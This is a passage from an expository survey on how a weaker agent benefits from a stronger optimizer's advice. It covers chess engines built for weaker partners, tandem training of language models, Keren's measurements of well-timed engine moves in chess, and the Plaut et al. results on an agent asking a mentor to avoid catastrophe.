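An optimizer that knows it will share the later moves with the agent can plan for the agent's mistakes. Suppose a coin toss before each follow-up decides which of them moves. The chance of finding each follow-up is then 0.75, and the sharp move is worth 0.75² ≈ 0.56. If the quiet move is still worth 0.6, even a perfect player should choose it.

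Hamade and colleagues (2024) studied this problem in chess with two team formats. In one, either a strong engine or its weaker partner is picked at random to make each move. In the other, called hand and brain, the strong engine names a type of piece and the partner chooses a move with it. The engine therefore needs to name a type of piece with which its partner is likely to find a good move, even if the engine itself would move a different one.

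Conventional engines were poor partners because they choose near-optimal moves without allowing for a partner. Hamade and colleagues developed three ways to make engines that work well with weaker players. In the team games, these engines did better than a leading engine based on AlphaZero, even though they were weaker at ordinary chess. An engine's playing strength is therefore different from its usefulness to a partner, and improving one can reduce the other.

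*Tandem Training for Language Models* (West, Anderson and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to mathematics problems. During training, a stronger model and a fixed weaker one wrote each solution together, switching at random, and the stronger model learned from solutions that reached the right answer. In one test, the stronger model initially used a special arithmetic notation in 99% of its solutions. The weaker model didn't use this notation, and within 20 training updates the stronger one had stopped using it too. The stronger model remained more accurate than the weaker one.

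In *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Jiao, Singhal and colleagues (2026) used the method with a newer model and harder mathematics. They trained one copy of the model to solve problems alone and another to solve them with the original, untrained model as its partner. The two copies were about equally good alone. When each took turns with the original model, one reasoning step at a time, the copy trained alone kept 94.3% of its solo score and the copy trained with a partner kept 99.8%. The score was the chance of solving a problem at least once in four attempts.

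This experiment shows that a model can become a better partner without getting worse at working alone, at least on these problems. However, the trained model still wrote every other step, so it could correct its partner's mistakes. An agent that gets one answer and then continues alone has no one to correct its later mistakes.

### Advantages that are easy to keep

A single strong move can keep most of its value if the rest of the game is easy. In the original pawn ending, Black can't win, so copying the pawn move can't hurt White. Suppose the agent has a 0.95 chance of finding the king move that must follow, and then a 0.95 chance of winning. If it fails at either step, it draws, as it would have without the advice. Copying the pawn move therefore raises its expected score by about 0.45, out of a possible 0.5.

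An advantage can also last through a long game if it is large enough to survive some mistakes. Suppose the agent has 20 more decisions to make and gets each one right with probability 0.95. If one mistake would forfeit the win, it wins 36% of the time. If it can make two mistakes and still win, it wins 92% of the time. A move that wins a queen may therefore be worth nearly as much to a weak player as to a strong one, while a move that keeps a narrow advantage may be worth much less to the weak player.

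In the random positions that Narayanan and colleagues tested, even the weakest players gained only slightly from moves chosen to suit them. This suggests that the difference between Q_opt and Q_agent often matters little in ordinary chess. Part of the reason may be that in many positions no single move matters much.

Outside chess, an advantage may be easier to keep because no opponent is looking for the most damaging response. When a strong programmer fixes half of a bug, the corrected code stays in the file while a weaker programmer works on the rest, although the weaker programmer can still break it.

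## Which state to ask in, and how much one answer has been worth

In many chess positions, no single move matters much, so an agent that can ask the optimizer only once should ask in the position where the answer would improve the agent's result most.

### Important states and actual mistakes

Torrey and Taylor (2013), in *Teaching on a Budget*, studied a teaching program that could suggest an action to a learning program only a fixed number of times. They measured the *importance* of a state as

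I(s) = max over a of Q(s, a) − min over a of Q(s, a)

This is the gap between the best and the worst available action, using the teacher's own estimates of Q. Importance is the most that advice could be worth in that state. The actual gain from hearing the best action is the agent's regret:

gain = max over a of Q(s, a) − Q(s, agent's own choice)

The table compares the two measures in the pawn ending and two invented positions. In the first invented position, Black has just captured White's queen and White can recapture.

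| Position | Best move | Agent's own move | Worst move | Importance | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious recapture | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Pawn ending | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Ordinary opening position | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.02 |

All three positions are equally important, but only the pawn ending is a good place to ask. Importance is a poor guide in chess because almost every position has some terrible move, such as giving away the queen, that even a weak player would avoid. Importance is more useful when the agent might choose any of the actions.

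Torrey and Taylor tested four ways to use 1,000 pieces of advice in the video game Pac-Man, enough to cover about half of one well-played game. The teacher could advise at every step until the advice ran out, save it for important states, or save it for important states where the student announced a wrong move. The fourth way was to try to predict the student's mistakes from its past behavior. When the teacher and student used the same learning method and represented the game the same way, saving advice for important states worked slightly better than giving it all at the start, and correcting announced mistakes worked better still.

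Predicting the student's mistakes sometimes worked as well as being told about them in advance, even when only 79% of the predictions were right. When the student saw the game very differently from the teacher, accuracy fell to 61%, and prediction did slightly worse than relying on importance alone. *Learning to Teach Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2017) describes how a teacher can learn when to advise without knowing what the student intends to do.

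These experiments tested students in separate games without advice to measure how quickly they had learned. The results show that the timing of advice matters, but they don't show how much one advised action adds to the result of the game in which the student receives it.

### When to use the only answer

An agent with one answer left should use it if the gain now is at least as large as the gain it can expect by waiting. Let W(n) be the expected gain from an unused answer when n positions are still to come. Then W(0) = 0 and

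W(n) = E[ max(gain now, W(n − 1)) ]

Suppose the optimizer's move would gain 0.4 in 10% of positions, 0.1 in 30% and nothing in the rest, with each position's gain independent of the others. One answer at a random time is worth 0.1 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.07. A helper that can see the gain in each position as it arises should always use the answer for a gain of 0.4, but should use it for a gain of 0.1 only in the last two positions. Before then, it should pass up 0.1 because waiting is worth at least 0.112.

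An agent that has to decide when to ask usually can't tell how much it would gain from an answer. Suppose it can only tell tense positions from quiet ones. Tense positions make up 30% of all positions, and include all those with a gain of 0.4 and two thirds of those with a gain of 0.1. The agent should ask in the first tense position it reaches, for an average gain of 0.2.

| Positions in the game | Random timing | Agent chooses when to ask | Helper chooses when to answer |
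|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| 5 | 0.07 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| 20 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.36 |

The answers come from the same optimizer in every column, so the differences in each row come entirely from timing.

A helper with two answers can be less selective. With two more positions still to come, a helper with one answer should use it only for a gain of at least 0.112, but a helper with two should use one for any gain above 0.028. The calculation assumes that using an answer doesn't affect which positions come later. In chess it does, so a practical rule also has to estimate how the game will go after the helper's move.

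### A few engine moves in a million games

Players who cheat with an engine also have to choose when to use it, because frequent help is easier to detect. Keren (2026), in *On the Effect of Cheating in Chess*, measured how much a few engine moves are worth in games between two copies of Stockfish, both limited to a rating of 1500, about the level of a solid club player. Stockfish at its maximum rating of 3190 could replace a limited number of White's moves. A later version of the paper, *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?*, reports averages over a million games each.

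Without help, White scored about 0.51, slightly more than half because it moves first. One engine move at a random moment raised this only to 0.512, and five raised it to 0.585, a gain of about 0.015 per move.

Keren then let the helper choose when to step in. Before each of White's moves, the helper sampled ten moves at each playing strength and compared their average expected scores. It stepped in if the average for its own moves was higher by at least a fixed threshold. When it could give several moves, each had its own threshold.

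| Engine moves allowed | Score with random timing | Thresholds | Score with thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.512 | 0.205 | 0.656 |
| 2 | 0.533 | 0.141, 0.199 | 0.762 |
| 3 | 0.553 | 0.133, 0.147, 0.193 | 0.838 |
| 4 | 0.570 | 0.154, 0.178, 0.199, 0.248 | 0.907 |

One well-timed move added almost twice as much as five random ones. In each row, the thresholds rise from one move to the next, as we would expect if a helper accepts smaller gains while it still has several moves left.

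The drawback of a fixed threshold is that it stays the same even as fewer chances remain in the game. Keren's other method was a stopping rule, which uses a move only if the gain now exceeds the expected gain from waiting. With this rule, one move gave a score of 0.705 and two gave 0.822. Under the Elo formula, these scores correspond to leads of about 150 and 265 rating points.

The rule seems to have missed few good opportunities. In the earlier version of the paper, when the rule called for help, Keren continued the game both with the helper stepping in immediately and with it waiting until the rule's next call. Keeping the better result raised the average score by only 0.018. Even that gain exaggerates what better timing could achieve, because the better of two uncertain results is higher on average through luck alone. Luck had a much larger effect when Keren replayed each game with help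 at each possible moment in turn and kept the best result. White then scored a perfect 1.0, because it needed to win only one of the many replays.

Keren also found that timing worked much better with Stockfish's forecasts adjusted to match how games between the weaker players actually ended. The adjustment brings the forecasts closer to Q_agent.

The helper saw both its own move and the moves White was likely to play, and it chose when to speak. The score of 0.705 therefore includes the benefit of the helper's judgment of the whole game, not just the value of learning the optimizer's move in a given position. An agent that chose when to ask would probably gain more than it would from random help, but less than the 0.195 gained from one move under the stopping rule.

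### What the figures imply for people

To see how the results might carry over to people, Keren compared games between engines with games between humans. He took positions in which Stockfish's adjusted forecast for White was above a given level after a given number of moves, and checked how the games ended. Humans scored about 0.08 less than the engines on average. The gap was wider later in the game and in positions that were better for White. It was fairly similar across rating levels, though somewhat smaller for stronger players.

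Subtracting 0.08 from 0.705 gives an estimated score of about 0.63 for a human who receives one well-timed move against an equal opponent. That is about 0.12 higher than without help, and equivalent to a lead of about 90 rating points.

The correction is rough because it comes from human games played without engine help. It reflects how often people fail to win good positions that arose from the players' own moves. A person might play worse or better than usual after an engine's move, whereas the weakened Stockfish plays the same way as before.

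Timing is also easier in games between engines, because the helper could sample White's likely moves by running Stockfish at White's own level. With a human player, it would have to predict the player's move, and even the best network Monroe and colleagues trained often got this wrong. Human mistakes may also do more or less damage than those of a weakened engine, so the figure for people could be above or below 0.63.

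### Kasparov's missed pawn move

A strong player may not need to be told the move. *A history of cheating in chess (4)* (Friedel, 2012) describes a game between Kasparov, then world champion, and Viswanathan Anand, the world number two, in Las Palmas on December 12, 1996. On move 20, Kasparov thought for a long time about pushing a pawn to g4, decided that it didn't work, and moved a bishop instead. The game ended in a draw after six hours.

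Friedel had followed the game with the chess program Fritz and told Kasparov afterwards that the pawn move would have won. Kasparov replied, "But I saw that! It didn't work." About fifteen years later, Kasparov said he would have worked out the pawn move and played it if Friedel had been allowed to come in and signal "now!" at the critical moment.

The timing of this so-called "one-bit" signal can carry more than one bit. The signal could have come at any of Kasparov's 63 moves or not at all, and if those 64 possibilities were equally likely, learning which one occurred would convey six bits. The signal's value would also depend on the player. Kasparov had already found the right move and needed a reason to keep calculating, but a beginner who heard "now!" would probably still have missed it.

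The game shows how such a signal might help, but it doesn't measure the effect. Kasparov made his claim after learning the answer, and people tell this story because the missed chance was striking. The pawn move may not even win, since the published analysis marks one reply, pushing a pawn to d5, as unclear.

Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist and international master who studies cheating in chess, responded in a letter published with McClain's *Professor builds better program to detect cheating in chess* (2012). He reported that a later program, Rybka 3, also chose the pawn move. He agreed that one-bit help was the main future threat, and said that his statistical tests would not detect help with a single move. He thought that a live audience might give such a signal unintentionally.

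But Regan also recalled a game from the 1978 US Championship in which an audience's excitement didn't help his opponent, Anatoly Lein. Regan had blundered, allowing checkmate in two moves, and people were running between the analysis room and the hall to see whether Lein had played it. Lein thought for 25 minutes and missed it, though he won anyway with another move.

In 2015, the grandmaster Vladislav Tkachiev staged a demonstration with a hidden earpiece. He believed that a player of his strength needed help only two or three times a game, according to ChessBase's *Tkachiev* (2015). An accomplice with a computer sent him key moves, and he won both blitz games against a grandmaster of similar strength. Two games are too few to tell how much the help contributed, and he sometimes received more than a single move, as when one message also included how to answer a likely reply.

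### How often an agent must ask a mentor

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies how often an agent has to ask for help over a long series of decisions to do almost as well as the stronger party it asks, which the paper calls a *mentor*. In each of T rounds, the agent sees the state and either chooses an action or asks the mentor, who shows what it would do in that state.

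The payoff in each round is the probability of avoiding a catastrophe, meaning any irreparable harm, so the product of the payoffs is the probability of getting through all T rounds safely. The agent never sees these probabilities and can learn only from the mentor's actions. Its regret here is the mentor's probability of getting through safely minus its own, and the mentor need not be perfect. Plaut and colleagues want this regret to approach zero as T grows, while the agent asks in a shrinking share of the rounds.

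This is possible only if an answer in one state is useful in others. If m(s) is the mentor's action in state s, the assumption of *local generalization* is that, for some constant L,

| U(s, m(s)) − U(s, m(s′)) | ≤ L × distance between s and s′

An action that the mentor would take in one state loses little value when taken in a similar state. This depends on how the distance between states is measured. A measure that counted only how far the pieces have moved would treat the two versions of the pawn ending as much too similar.

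Local generalization alone is not enough. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the share of rounds in which the agent asks the mentor a question approaches zero, the agent's regret can approach 1 in the worst case. A catastrophe is then almost certain, even though the mentor would always avoid one.

The proof divides the possible states into many small sections, each with its own safe action. An answer in one section gives no information about the others. A wrong action adds very little risk in any single round, but the risk adds up over many rounds. Suppose L is 1 and there are a million rounds, 10,000 sections and 1,000 questions. The agent can ask in at most 10% of the sections, so it has to guess in the rest and is wrong there about half the time. Each wrong action adds an average risk of 0.000025, and the chance of getting through all the rounds is at most about 1 in 77,000.

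The agent can do well if it knows a sufficiently simple set of policies that includes the mentor's. The set is simple enough if it has a finite *Littlestone dimension*, a measure of how hard it is to learn when an adversary chooses the states. A finite *VC dimension*, a less demanding requirement, is also enough if the states are not too concentrated in any small region.

The algorithm keeps a weight for each policy in a suitable approximation of this set. It queries the mentor at random times and lowers the weights of policies that disagree with the answers, which limits how many mistakes the agent makes. Before acting, it picks a policy at random according to the weights and checks whether the mentor has taken the proposed action in a similar enough state. If not, it queries the mentor. This check limits how much harm each mistake can do.

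The agent doesn't know how much is at stake, so it asks in states where its earlier answers don't apply, rather than in the most important states. One answer can also help in many later states, so a question in a common kind of state is more valuable than the gain in that state alone.

The number of questions depends heavily on *n*, the number of dimensions needed to describe a state. In the 2024 paper, it grows roughly as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), while regret shrinks roughly as T^(−1/(2n+1)). *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number of questions to roughly T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). The table applies these formulas to a million rounds, ignoring constants and other factors, so it shows how the requirement grows rather than how many questions a real agent would need.

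| Dimensions | Share of rounds with a question, 2024 | Share of rounds with a question, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 3% |
| 10 | 72% | 53% |
| 100 | 97% | 93% |

The share falls toward zero as the number of rounds grows, but very slowly when states have many dimensions. The agent needs enough answers to cover the space of possible states, and that number grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

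The 2025 paper also covers environments where the agent's actions affect which states come next and some mistakes are permanent. Without outside help or other assumptions, no agent can guarantee a good result in such environments. For example, one of two untried actions might lead to high rewards forever and the other to low rewards forever, and the agent can't tell beforehand which is which.

Plaut and colleagues start the mentor and the agent from the same state, let each act separately, and compare their total rewards. If the agent ends up in a bad state, the comparison counts the rewards the mentor would have earned by avoiding it. They prove that the agent's average loss per round approaches zero. The proof splits the loss into two parts, one from reaching worse states than the mentor and one from acting worse than the mentor would in the states the agent reaches. The agent limits both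 by asking the mentor again whenever it reaches an unfamiliar state.

Two papers from 2019, one by Maillard and colleagues and one by Kosoy, gave guarantees for settings where mistakes can be permanent, but only with a finite number of states, so that the agent could eventually ask about each one. Kosoy also showed that an agent can do better than its mentor in the long run if the mentor takes only safe actions and has some chance of taking the best one.

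Plaut and colleagues say their algorithm is not ready for practical use. It needs a perfect way to measure how unfamiliar a state is, and part of it requires a great deal of computation. It also starts with no data, so an agent that began with a record of past decisions might need to ask far fewer questions.

If there is no mentor, the agent may be able to decline to act. In *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025), declining always gives a reward of 0, while acting gives at most 1 but can give an arbitrarily large negative reward. If the states are drawn independently from the same distribution, an agent can learn to do well by experimenting only where a mistake can't be catastrophic. But if every state is too far from what it knows, it can't safely find out where acting would give a positive reward.
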